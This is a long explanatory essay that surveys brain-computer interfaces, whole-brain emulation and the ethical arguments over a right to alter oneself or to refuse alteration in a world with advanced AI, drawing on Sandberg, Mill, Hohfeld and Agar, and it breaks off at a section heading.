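# Preserving human choice over self-modification and augmentation in a world with advanced AI

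## What are the four options, and how close is each of them?

Human self-modification is the deliberate use of technology to change one's own body or mind. For decades, bioethicists mainly discussed changes made through drugs, surgery and genes. Advanced AI has widened the subject. Companies now build devices that connect the brain to a computer, and a small scientific field is working towards running whole brains as software. If these techniques mature, people could have different kinds of minds, and someone will have to decide who changes. That decision could fall to each person, a government, an employer, or perhaps an AI system that people have put in charge.

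Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A post-AGI order is the laws, institutions and distribution of power in a society that has either one. Much of the debate about that order is about whether it should leave people free to alter themselves and equally free to refuse.

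### Four options on one scale

A person could stay unaltered. Ordinary medicine and tools do not count as alteration here, so someone who wears glasses, takes blood-pressure tablets and carries a phone with AI software is still unaltered.

Augmentation raises a capacity of the body or brain above the normal human range while the person remains a separate biological individual. A healthy surgeon who controls a third, robotic arm through a brain implant would be augmented.

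Merging joins a brain to an AI so closely that much of the person's thinking happens in the machine. *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) sketches how it might begin. Bashkansky left OpenAI for Conduit, a start-up that trains models to turn brain recordings, taken without surgery, into text. In the sketch of a working morning in 2027, Bashkansky puts on a headband and reviews an AI agent's graphs. Every ten seconds, a model turns half-formed reactions, such as confusion at a label, into written instructions, and the agent carries them out. That is still closer to a very fast keyboard than to a merger. In the 2030 version, AI companies train their models to take in the encoded thoughts directly, and it becomes harder to say where the person's thinking stops.

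Uploading, which researchers call whole-brain emulation, copies a brain's structure and workings into a computer that then runs the mind. Whether the running copy would be the same person is disputed. No human has been uploaded. The nearest real case came in March 2026, when the San Francisco company Eon Systems put a software replica of a fruit fly's brain in control of a virtual body (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026).

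The borders between these options are not sharp. A cochlear implant permanently adds electronics that stimulate the auditory nerve so that a deaf person can hear, yet its wearer counts as unaltered because the device treats a loss and does not take hearing past the normal range. A memory implant is harder to classify. It would restore something in a patient with dementia, but the same hardware might push a healthy law student's recall well past what anyone has naturally. In *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces*, released on 2 November 2026, RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, set out a continuum for such cases that runs from treatment through restoration, assistance and optimisation to augmentation. One headset can fall at several points on it depending on purpose, user and context, as Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules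 for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026) recounts.

Constant reliance on an AI assistant is a borderline case at the other end of the scale, because nothing enters the body. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, treats the spread of AI into every part of life as the start of the merge. Similarly, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, included close friendship with a chatbot in a 2017 blog post as one form that merging could take. Brown (2026) reposted an essay objecting that becoming best friends with an AI hardly sounds like a true merge. Both views are partly right. A person who drafts every letter and settles every decision with an assistant may have moved more thinking into a machine than a patient whose implant moves a cursor, but that person can still put the phone down. Merging, as defined here, requires both a close physical link and a large share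 of the thinking to be done by the machine, so the heavy user of an assistant still counts as unaltered, though only just.

### What AGI and superintelligence would change

AI could bring the more distant options closer. It already interprets the data that brain-computer interfaces produce, and the Council of the EU (2024) described it as a key to faster and cheaper research on them. GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, describes researchers using AI models to analyse huge neural datasets and build predictive models of brain processes. AGI could do much more of that research itself.

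The other change is in bargaining power. People who turn down a new technology have usually kept some leverage, because employers needed their work and governments needed their taxes. If AI does most of that work, that leverage shrinks, and people who want to stay unaltered may have little left. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes Altman as expecting "whole classes of jobs going away", though he also expects the world to grow rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before.

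### Brain-computer interfaces at the end of 2026

A brain-computer interface records activity in the brain and turns it into commands for a machine. Neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and an electrode close to a neuron picks up the voltage change. In the motor cortex, the region that commands movement, neurons fire at different rates for different intended movements. They still fire this way in many people whose spinal cord no longer carries the commands to the limbs.

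A decoder is the software that exploits this pattern. During calibration the participant imagines following a target on a screen while the software counts the spikes on each electrode over a small fraction of a second. It then fits a formula that links counts to movement. In the simplest version this is

*v* = *Wr* + *b*

where *r* is the list of spike counts, *v* is the intended velocity of the cursor, and the software picks the weights *W* and the constant *b* so that *v* matches the target's motion as closely as possible. After that the target can go, and the formula drives the cursor. More elaborate decoders use neural networks, and a speech decoder puts out sounds or words instead of a velocity. In each case the device has learned a correlation for a particular task. The idea that these interfaces read minds is a widespread misconception, as the Open Knowledge Foundation's *8 recommendations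 to shape the future of our brain commons* (2026) points out.

In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016. An accident had left Arbaugh paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a mouth stick to tap a screen. Vance describes in *The Merge* how a surgeon opened Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine electrode threads into the motor cortex, to let Arbaugh move a cursor and play chess by intention alone. Vance calls Arbaugh "the closest thing we have to a cyborg", but the implant counts as restoration on the RAND continuum because most people can do the same things with a hand.

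Neuralink's threads penetrate the cortex, while other designs lie on the brain's surface or sit inside one of its veins. By November 2026 Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants and had permission from the US Food and Drug Administration to start LINK, which the company describes as the first pivotal trial of an implantable interface in the United States. A pivotal trial is a late-stage study that regulators can use to decide whether to allow sales. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) notes that the company gave neither a number of participants nor an end date, and that the implant remains investigational. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells for voluntary movement, may be eligible. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active studies of device control and speech and an upcoming one on vision, all for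 people with severe impairments.

Evidence on the safety of brain implants is limited. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviewed the published evidence as implants began to move from short laboratory sessions into long-term and home use. The studies are small and some share patients, long-term follow-up is incomplete, and few researchers have been able to examine devices after removal. Reported harms include wound and neurological complications around surgery, as well as the loss of functions that participants had come to depend on. Tu declines to treat any implant design as generally safe. A paralysed patient may reasonably accept that uncertainty, but a healthy person has much more to lose and, so far, very little to gain.

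The central finding of the RAND Europe and Centre for Future Generations report is that no commercially available interface has shown robust augmentation beyond normal human capability under real-world conditions. The study draws on nine structured interviews with researchers and company staff in five countries, and on a Brussels workshop that worked through seven scenarios. That is a small base for a forecast, but it better supports a negative finding about products on sale, because a single counterexample would have been easy to notice. The finding does not rule out laboratory results or narrow gains that fade outside the laboratory.

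According to Nexithon Technologies, the experts expect the first real enhancement to be in the control of external devices, followed by the decoding of speech without surgery. New senses, delivered by implants, are a medium-to-long-term prospect. Cognitive and emotional enhancement needs deeper neuroscience and better predictive models of the brain. The report gives no dates. Bashkansky predicts that within a couple of years thought will be the main way people talk to their AIs. That is compatible with the experts' ordering, but Bashkansky is a founding researcher at a company building a product to do this, and the Open Knowledge Foundation found a significant gap between what consumer neurotechnology firms advertise and what their devices can do.

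Merging is further off than any of these. The best probes record several thousand neurons at once, and the human brain has 86 billion. Current implants also mostly carry signals out of the brain, whereas a mind that ran partly in a machine would need detailed signals going back in. Hensing and Schlecht (2025), in *Action Potentials*, think progress could become self-reinforcing once adoption passes a tipping point, with interfaces becoming a platform as common as the smartphone. Rivalry between states may also speed progress. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Future of Health Care*, report a warning in a US national security analysis that China is overtaking American development.

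### Uploading: scan, reconstruct, simulate

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of the field. Uploading would take three steps.

The first option is to scan the brain. After death, technicians fix the brain chemically, remove it, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain, so nobody could upload with present methods and also carry on as before.

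In the second step, reconstruction, AI software aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of which neurons connect to which.

The third is to simulate. Each neuron becomes an equation. A common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire model,

τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *RI*

in which *V* is the cell's voltage, *V*₀ its resting level, *I* the incoming current, *R* the cell's resistance and τ the time over which charge leaks away. Input pushes the voltage up and the leak pulls it back. When *V* crosses a threshold the model neuron fires, resets, and sends a pulse to every neuron to which the connectome links it.

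The wiring alone does not determine how the brain behaves, because how strongly one cell drives another depends partly on receptors and transmitters, and electron microscopy captures little about them. So modellers also want recordings of the living brain, ideally the same one they later slice. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts recorded roughly 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*.

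Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. Chatbots that imitate a particular person are simulations, and they are not a step towards uploading.

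Taking their survey together with the newer fly map, the state of the art looks like this:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten complete maps | reproduce basic behaviours in a virtual body |
| Fruit fly | about 166,700 in brain and nerve cord | complete, in both sexes | whole brain, driving a virtual body |
| Mouse | about 70 million | a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | partial circuits, with much of the wiring inferred |
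| Human | 86 billion | a cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | feasibility tests at close to full scale, with simplified biology |

The largest map so far is of the male fruit fly's complete brain and nerve cord. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced it in September 2026, after a decade of work. The map contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and developers were soon running it as a network. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) describes versions that play Doom and trade Bitcoin. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the developer decides what each neural output controls.

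Eon's fly is the more informative experiment. Its 139,255 model neurons and roughly fifty million synapses, mapped from a real brain, made a simulated body walk, turn and groom its antennae without using any recorded motion. Nexithon Technologies puts the accuracy of its behaviour at 91 per cent. But the replica cannot form memories, because its connections never change. On the scale that Zanichelli and colleagues use, a fixed network sits at the "pure simulation" end for plasticity, however accurate its wiring. This may not matter much for a fly that walks, but being unable to form memories would remove most of a person's reason to upload.

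Estimates of how long the rest will take depend on the bottleneck considered. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

Mapping is the part that AI has already sped up. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. By 2025 better software had cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, at least for small volumes of tissue. The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. A human map would still cost $8.6 trillion at $100 a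 neuron, or something like $100 billion at the $1 a neuron that the summary projects for 2030.

Recording the activity of every neuron in a living mammal's brain is very hard because of physical limits that better software does not remove. Modellers would have to infer function from structure, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. A superintelligence might find a way, but it would still need to run experiments, which take time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines the hope that emulated people could supply trusted human thinking during the critical period when superintelligence is developing. On current evidence, they would probably arrive too late, unless they were built by the same AI whose arrival they were meant to make safer.

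### What company leaders have said

Altman's 2017 post "The Merge" left little room for people to stay unaltered. Humanity could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence", a start-up program that runs once and is then no longer used, or work out a successful merge, which Altman called "probably our best-case scenario". Altman's 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" is milder. It describes science moving so fast that a breakthrough in materials one year might lead to "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces" the next, and it predicts that many people will go on living much as before while some decide to "plug in". The essay treats staying unaltered as a normal preference, but it does not explain why this would now be safe when the 2017 post had treated it as a dead end.

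Altman also has a stake in the outcome because he co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company's long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI led its $252 million seed round, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs in Push Toward Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Neuralink's stated mission, quoted in *Humanity 2.0*, is to restore autonomy to people with unmet medical needs today and "unlock human potential tomorrow". Musk, in Vance's account, expects humans and machines to become one. These are statements of intent from people who are raising money, and the trials described above are far from achieving these aims. But the statements show that two of the best-funded companies in the field regard treatment as a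 first step.

### Two separate questions

Altman pictures some people plugging in while others carry on, which assumes that each person decides. Whether each person should decide is a moral question. There may be reasons to forbid everyone from making some changes, or even to expect everyone to make them, and anyone defending individual choice has to answer those reasons.

Whether people have a real choice depends on money, law and power. Nexithon Technologies describes a worker who is told that the company's brain-monitoring headband is optional but knows that promotion depends on wearing it. The worker is free to refuse, but may lose their career by doing so. A society could grant everyone the right to stay unaltered and still leave them in the same position, if augmented people held the good jobs and AI did the rest. A secure income and honest courts would protect whatever choices the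 law allowed, but people would still have to decide which choices it should allow.

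## Is there a right to alter oneself, and a right to refuse?

Most people who want to leave these choices to the individual appeal to morphological freedom, the proposed right to change one's own body and mind or to refuse to change them. The phrase comes from transhumanism, a movement whose members want to use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Max More, one of its founding philosophers, wrote about the idea in the magazine *Extropy* in 1993. He treated it as an ability to reshape oneself at will through surgery, genetic engineering, nanotechnology or uploading. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* also treats it as an ability, listing "freedom of form" among the things posthuman beings would have.

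The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (2001) argued that anyone who accepts a few familiar rights must also accept a right to alter oneself. He made the argument in *Morphological Freedom*, a Berlin talk published in its current form in 2013.

### From the right to life to the right to change

The derivation runs as follows.

1. People have a right to life, which means that nobody may prevent them from surviving. Without it, no other right is of any use.
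2. They have a right to seek happiness, because there is little point in protecting a life that has no chance of going well.
3. Both rights require freedom. People must act in their own interest to survive, and they differ over what happiness is. Even those who share a goal often disagree about how to reach it, so they need room to try different ways.
4. Life and freedom require a right to one's own body. Anyone who can threaten or control a person's body can make that person obey.
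5. Freedom and the right to one's body together give a right to modify it. If someone's happiness depends on a bodily change, whether that is dyed hair or a different sex, then the freedom to seek happiness includes the freedom to make the change.

Sandberg extends the right to alter oneself to the brain. Thinking depends on brain activity, so a ban on changing the brain would keep people from mental states they might otherwise have reached. On his view, the right covers memory implants as well as tattoos.

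The argument covers only informed, consenting adults. Sandberg sets aside mental illness, beings that are not yet persons, and deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems, arguing that every ethical system has messy borderline cases. These exclusions were reasonable enough in 2001, but they are less satisfactory now, because merging with an AI would probably change what a person wants and so fall almost entirely outside the argument.

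The fifth step is also weaker than it looks. Step four defends the right to one's body by pointing to what other people could do with it, which is a reason to keep others out but not a reason to let people do whatever they like to themselves. Permission to alter oneself has to come from the general freedom in step three, and a critic can accept step four while thinking that this freedom is narrower. The right to refuse and the right to alter oneself therefore rest on different premises.

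### Protection from other people's plans

Sandberg thinks that possibly the most compelling argument for a right to alter oneself is that it would protect people from coercive biomedicine. Banning the technology would not protect them, because researchers in many countries develop it for good reasons. A widely accepted right might, since compulsory change is harder to defend among people who believe that each person controls their own body.

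Sandberg imagines a health official in a country with public health care. New treatments could restore function to many disabled people, and the official notices that curing them would cost less than supporting them. Many would gladly accept, but others have built a sense of self around their disability and would experience a compulsory cure as an attack on their dignity. A ban on forced treatment would stop the official from ordering the cure, but not from denouncing those who declined it as irresponsible and wasteful of public money. So Sandberg wants a right to have a different body, backed by laws against discrimination and by a tolerant public. A later official might similarly see unaltered people as citizens who insist on an expensive way of living.

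Sandberg also argues that although individuals may make mistakes as often as governments do, an individual's mistake mostly affects that individual, while a government's affects everyone under it. Governments and large organisations have committed the worst abuses of biomedicine.

Advanced AI challenges this argument, because a superintelligence might make far fewer mistakes in planning people's bodies than they would themselves. In *Yes, we can! But should we?*, Fekete (2026) argues that even a perfect prediction of someone's preferences would not give the predictor ownership of that person's life, a reason that does not depend on error rates. Fekete, chief science officer at brain.space, a company that measures brain activity, favours developing ways to reshape experience but defends the freedom to refuse them just as firmly.

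### Could a society protect only refusal?

A society can coherently have a right not to change oneself without a right to change oneself. Many countries, for example, let adults refuse any medicine but ban some drugs. Sandberg describes the two rights as two sides of the same coin, but this isn't literally true.

Ethicists already have a concept, bodily integrity, for a right that protects only refusal. It requires others not to coerce a person's body, and *Defending an inclusive right to genital and bodily integrity for children* treats it as distinct from bodily autonomy and not reducible to it. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right*, describe an analogous right to mental integrity, which protects against some kinds of nonconsensual interference with the mind. People outside philosophy make the same distinction. In European focus groups on organ donation, participants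 insisted on a right to refuse, and *The "spare parts person"?* distinguishes this defensive right from the broader idea that people may do as they please with their bodies.

Kant's ethics could give a reason to accept a right to refuse alteration but not a right to alter oneself. *A Kantian ethics approach to moral bioenhancement* explains that Kant held that people must not do anything degrading to their own bodies. A follower of Kant could therefore condemn some alterations without being entitled to impose others. However, people disagree widely over what counts as degrading, a difficulty the article takes from the philosopher Chadwick.

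Someone can also support a right to alter oneself without supporting a right to refuse. A later essay by Sandberg, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, discusses thinkers who believe that humanity has a duty to become posthuman. They can welcome many alterations, but they think a person who hesitates is failing to contribute to the future of the species.

So the claim fails as a matter of logic, but it is stronger as a claim about politics. A rule that only protects people from forced change depends on the support of those who feel threatened. Sandberg expects fewer people to feel threatened as implants become familiar, which would leave the rule with few defenders just when somebody wanted to break it. A right that also gives people something they want would keep gaining supporters. This is plausible, but Sandberg offers no evidence for it, and the opposite could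 happen if people who love their implants come to regard those who refuse them as a nuisance.

A society that protected only refusal would also have to define the body that a person may keep. If replacing a worn-out cochlear implant counts as maintenance, then someone who had a memory implant fitted abroad can ask for a replacement on the same grounds. Sandberg expects any such definition to look arbitrary and to change with each new device. That is probably right, though societies accept many arbitrary lines, such as the voting age.

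Enforcement is the larger worry, because officials who ban alterations have to decide which bodies and minds are acceptable. Fekete objects that a government that sets the proper range of experience is in effect choosing its citizens' minds for them. Officials could acquire that power to preserve unaltered minds and later use it to change them. They might not, since stopping an operation intrudes less on a person than performing one. Still, the possibility gives unaltered people a selfish reason to defend other people's freedom to alter themselves.

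### What else could the right rest on?

The libertarian case rests on self-ownership. People own their bodies, so they may alter them and keep others out, much as they may with a house. This protects change and refusal equally. But when More (1996) listed the components of self-ownership in an email about the *Extropian Principles*, a statement of transhumanist values, they included personal responsibility, self-esteem and respect for others, which together seem to describe character more than property rights. More (1998) had doubts about the term and considered renaming the principle "Personal Autonomy". In a passage that Fabulich (1998) quoted in reply, More explained that to "own your emotions" means to accept them and has nothing to do with property rights in feelings.

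John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues, without relying on a theory of ownership, that society may compel a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. An adult's own good is a reason to persuade them, but not to force them. Mill also valued "experiments in living", and Sandberg calls self-alteration a literal example. Nobody can reliably predict how a complex brain will respond to a change, so the first users produce knowledge that more cautious people can draw on. Perhaps they also owe others a record of what happened. The same reasoning supports refusal, since an experiment teaches very little without a comparison group. But Mill held that people may not sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to end it.

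Hopkins (2008), in *Is enhancement worthy of being a right?*, thinks that autonomy alone is the weakest foundation for a right to enhancement, because it supports self-impairment as well as self-improvement and gives no reason to want either. Appealing to it also encourages people to declare a right to anything they desire, which weakens every right. Hopkins would rather show that enhancement serves basic interests, meaning the things people need for a life worth having. The usual list includes life, health, bodily integrity, play, friendship, a classical form of autonomy, religion, beauty and knowledge. On this account, a memory implant deserves protection because it helps people pursue knowledge, an aim that Hopkins regards as part of human nature.

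That makes enhancement look reasonable, but it gives less support to people who refuse. If an implant would prevent dementia, someone who declines it damages their own health and knowledge, and can defend the choice only if autonomy and bodily integrity outweigh the rest of the list. An unusual change is also hard to justify on the interests account. Todd Huffman had a magnet implanted in a fingertip and could then feel the fields around motors and live cables. Sandberg can fit a new sense like this into the account only by appealing to curiosity or a need to explore.

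Cognitive liberty is the proposed right to control one's own mental processes, free from compelled or secret interference. Wrye Sententia, who helped develop the idea in the early 2000s, defined it as freedom to control one's "consciousness and electrochemical thought process", and *On Neurorights* reports Sententia's view that nearly every other freedom depends on it. *Cognitive Compelling Interests* quotes the legal scholar Jan-Christoph Bublitz, who describes it as a right to determine what is on and in one's own mind. According to Discover, the version in Ienca and Andorno's *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017) explicitly includes both a right to alter one's mental states by technical means and a right to refuse to do so.

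Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, told Shah in *Nita Farahany* that there should be an international human right to "self-determination of our brains and mental experiences". Judicature's *The Battle for Your Brain* describes her 2023 book arguing for this right. Any version of the right has to distinguish interference from ordinary influence, because every conversation changes the listener's brain a little.

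| Foundation | Staying unaltered | Augmentation | Merging | Uploading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ownership | Yes | Yes | Yes, but ownership is unclear if a company owns the machine | Covers giving up the old body; the copy might own itself |
| Mill's liberty principle | Yes | Yes, unless it harms others | Yes, unless it harms others or ends the person's freedom | Same limits as merging |
| Basic interests | Only if autonomy or bodily integrity outweighs the benefits refused | Yes, if it serves a basic interest | Depends on what the person loses | Depends on whether the person survives |
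| Cognitive liberty | Yes, for the mind | Yes for memory or mood, no for a stronger heart | Yes | Yes on Bublitz's wording; doubtful on Sententia's, since a computer has no electrochemical thought process |

None of the four settles the case of uploading, because each protects a person's authority over themselves, and the uploaded copy might be someone else.

### Liberty, claim and immunity

People who agree that there is a right to a memory implant may still disagree about what it obliges others to do. Sandberg's *Review of the cyborg bill of rights 1.0* uses a scheme from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who broke rights down into components. A liberty means that nobody may stop the holder from acting, a claim means that others must help, and an immunity means that nobody can change the holder's legal status because of the choice. Hohfeld would have counted other people's duty not to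 interfere as a claim too, but it is simpler here to treat it as part of the liberty.

Suppose Ines and Jonas are healthy law students. Ines wants an implant that would improve her recall far beyond the normal range, and Jonas does not want one.

If both have only a liberty, no official may stop Ines from finding a willing surgeon, and nobody may put an implant in Jonas. Sandberg's original right provides only this. A person who wants green skin may get it, but others need not help. Jonas can use his liberty without spending anything, whereas Ines has to pay for an operation. Ines also needs what Hohfeld called a power. Her consent makes the surgeon's act an operation rather than an assault, and she can withdraw it.

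A claim would oblige others to help, perhaps by making the public health service pay for the implant. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues included fair access to augmentation in their list of proposed rights for the brain, but Ienca and Andorno left it out of theirs, as *On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation* notes. *A Critical Perspective on NeuroRights* objects that such a claim would create new social, academic and professional standards, and so put pressure on people who decline. Paying for Ines's implant could make life harder for Jonas. He would then need claims of his own, such as a claim to a route into the profession that does not require superhuman recall.

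An immunity probably matters most to Jonas. With one, he could not lose his vote, custody of his children or his standing as a competent adult for refusing the implant, even if most voters came to think that unaltered people reason badly. Ines needs an immunity too, in case the majority turns against people with implants. But an immunity protects only legal status. It would not stop a law firm from preferring to hire people with implants, even though that preference may put Jonas under heavy pressure to get one.

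### The activists' bills of rights

Activists have tried to put these ideas into legal language. The five articles of Rich MacKinnon's Cyborg Bill of Rights 1.0 would protect people from having their parts removed or shut down without due process, and would let them alter their bodies without being coerced into alteration. They would also give people a growing ownership stake in devices built into them, authority over any software or other agents inside their bodies, and equal rights if they are legally recognised "mutants". The ownership article would matter to Ines if the maker of her implant went bankrupt or tried to change the terms of service.

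Sandberg is sympathetic to the draft in his review but thinks it would be hard to enforce, asking, "How do you enforce sovereignty against spyware?" The article on mutants also covers only those whom the law already recognises. Sandberg would give rights to any being with the right kind of mind, whatever it is made of, including a brain emulation. Even then, if a woman keeps much of her thinking in the cloud or in someone else's brain, it is hard to say where the holder of the right ends. Merging would make this an everyday legal problem.

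Zoltan Istvan, who ran for US president for the Transhumanist Party, took a Transhumanist Bill of Rights to the US Capitol in December 2015. Its third article, which Sloat quotes in *Why Morphological Freedom Is a Fantasy*, lets people do with their bodies or intelligence "whatever one wants so long as it doesn't hurt anyone else". That implies a right to refuse but, unlike MacKinnon's draft, doesn't state it. The second article, printed in the appendix to Fuller (2016), *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism*, would forbid governments to let cultural or religious views impede life-extension science. A town could then not legally vote to keep the research out on religious grounds, though residents could still refuse life-extension treatment for themselves.

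### Objections and replies

Some critics read these arguments as property claims and object that people do not own their bodies. *An Innate Despair* argues that morphological freedom makes the body external to the person and replaceable, when it should be the basis of individuality. Defenders can answer that the right does not depend on ownership. Mill's principle does not require it, and Sandberg holds that there is no dividing line between body and mind, which hardly treats the body as a mere possession. The right to refuse can also rest on reciprocity, which *Why the way we consider the body matters* uses as the basis for respecting other people's bodies. The critics' objection keeps much of its force against uploading, which does treat the body as replaceable.

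Sloat sees another problem with the idea that a person's body is only their own, which is that changes to reproductive cells pass to descendants who never agreed to them. Sandberg's derivation of a right to alter oneself deals with consenting adults, so it cannot by itself justify heritable changes, which fall under the question of harm to others.

Sandberg concedes that the right cannot work without a great deal of tolerance, yet holds that nobody may overrule the right "no matter what the social circumstances are". Adam Keiper, writing in The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, objects that this is self-defeating, because tolerance is itself a shared value that communities have to teach and practise, and a freedom that dissolves shared values will dissolve tolerance too. Keiper also doubts that people are becoming more tolerant of unusual bodies, given that around 90 per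 cent of prenatal diagnoses of Down's syndrome end in abortion.

One commenter replied that most transhumanists would limit the freedom wherever it violates other people's rights. That answers the charge of lawlessness, but not Keiper's point about where tolerance comes from. Even if a law forbids an employer to dismiss someone for having a strange body, colleagues may still shun them. Keiper is right that the freedom depends on a culture it cannot guarantee, but religious freedom depends on culture in the same way and has often survived. Keiper would need to show that wide freedom over the body erodes tolerance, and the post gives no evidence of this.

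The objection about money is harder to answer. Gregor Wolbring, a disability scholar, argues that a bare liberty to alter oneself favours the most able, because they set the standard of normal ability and nobody has a duty to help those who fall behind it. The critic Dale Carrico argues that consent means little without trustworthy information, health care and perhaps a guaranteed income. Fuller relates the problem to John Locke's social contract, which assumed that people were roughly equal in their strengths and weaknesses and so needed one another. Radical alteration could end that equality. Istvan and other politically minded transhumanists have campaigned for a basic income, which, as Fuller points out, would let people try a new form without being stuck with it if it went badly.

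Sandberg first replied in 2001 that technology gets cheaper and spreads in much less than a human generation. The later essay treats the dispute as one between liberals and social democrats about resources, not about what the right is. In the review of the cyborg bill, Sandberg is pleased that others want society to help people transform themselves, but worries about who would pay and who would set the priorities.

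Falling prices resolve only part of the objection. Fekete describes a loop in which wealth buys capability and capability brings more wealth, so those who start first may be far ahead by the time the price comes down. Cheap augmentation could even be worse than expensive augmentation for people who refuse it. While only the rich have implants, Jonas is one of many people without one. Once anyone can afford one, employers may see his unaided memory as a choice and hold him responsible for it.

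### Where the right runs out

In his later essay, Sandberg accepts that a right to alter oneself gives little help, on its own, in deciding which changes go too far. On safety, he looks at how people handle risk, partly because it is hard to compare the value of one person's new sense with that of another's body art. He suggests asking whether the person would still want the change if a doctor could supervise it with complete pain relief. Someone seeking a new ability would welcome the offer, while someone seeking pain or attention would have little reason to accept it.

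People also set limits for themselves. In a 2008 survey that Sandberg cites, between 35 and 54 per cent of students were willing to enhance traits such as reflexes, rote memory or mathematical ability, but only 13 per cent would enhance their empathy and 9 per cent their kindness. They wanted to improve their abilities without changing who they were. The survey is mildly reassuring about a society that leaves the choice open, but the students were under no pressure to keep up with augmented rivals.

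The firmest limit on the right to alter oneself comes from the right's own justification. If the right is based on a person's interests, it excludes changes that defeat those interests, which in Sandberg's view would nearly always rule out a permanent loss of intelligence. If it is based on a demanding idea of autonomy, it excludes changes that destroy the capacity to govern oneself. Ines could then have her implant and later have it removed, but she would have no right to a merger that let the machine, or the company running it, decide whether she could ever leave.

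## Should transformation be forbidden to everyone, or required of everyone?

Some people think neither Ines nor Jonas should make the decision. Opponents of radical change want the law to stop Ines and everyone like her because of what humanity could lose. Others would make Jonas change so that he is less of a danger to everybody else. A few go further and hope better minds will replace humanity as a whole.

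### Agar's argument from the species

The philosopher Nicholas Agar made one of the fullest cases against radical enhancement in his 2010 book *Humanity's End*. He defines it in *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010) as raising human abilities to levels that "greatly exceed what is currently possible". He does not oppose enhancement in general, and an earlier book of his defended parents who want to enhance their future children. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) explains that his benchmarks are Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the 122 years that Jeanne Calment lived. A genetic change that let someone run like Bolt would be moderate, while built-in machinery that let them run like a cheetah would be radical. Ines's implant would be radical if it took her recall far past that of anyone who has ever lived.

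John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, reconstructed the argument in *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011). In outline, it runs:

1. Humans should pursue what promotes or honours their values, and should not pursue what fails to.
2. Experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another.
3. Radical enhancement may produce beings who are not human.
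4. So it may produce beings whose lives lack value by human standards.
5. So humans should not pursue radical enhancement.

Danaher supplied the first premise, which Agar leaves unstated. The second is Agar's own, which he calls species relativism. Bronstein's *Book review* (2010) illustrates it with chimpanzees, who pick lice from one another's hair. Few people would want a life built around that, and a posthuman might not want one built around chess. For the third premise, Agar relies on a standard biological definition of a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. He thinks there is a good chance that radical enhancement would create barriers to reproduction.

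The word "may" makes the premise too weak to support the conclusion on its own, because people do many things that may turn out badly. Agar therefore adds a precautionary principle, which requires defenders of an action that might lead to a terrible outcome to show that it will not. Danaher, drawing on the philosopher Neil Manson, warns that this principle is incomplete until somebody specifies which damage counts, how good the evidence must be, and what remedy follows. If the mere possibility of great loss justifies a worldwide ban, it also rules out the ban, since the forbidden research might have led to a cure for dementia.

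Agar also argues that people who stay as they are would have reason to fear those who change. Moral reciprocity is difficult between beings of very different power. If the gap between posthumans and humans were like the gap between humans and chimpanzees, posthumans might use humans merely as a means. Bronstein cites Agar's example of medical research: people with centuries of life at stake would have good reason to experiment on people with only decades to live. Even kind posthumans might restrict human freedom for reasons that humans could not understand. This second argument does not depend on species relativism, because Jonas could share all of Ines's values and still worry about what she could do to him.

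### People who change and beings who are made

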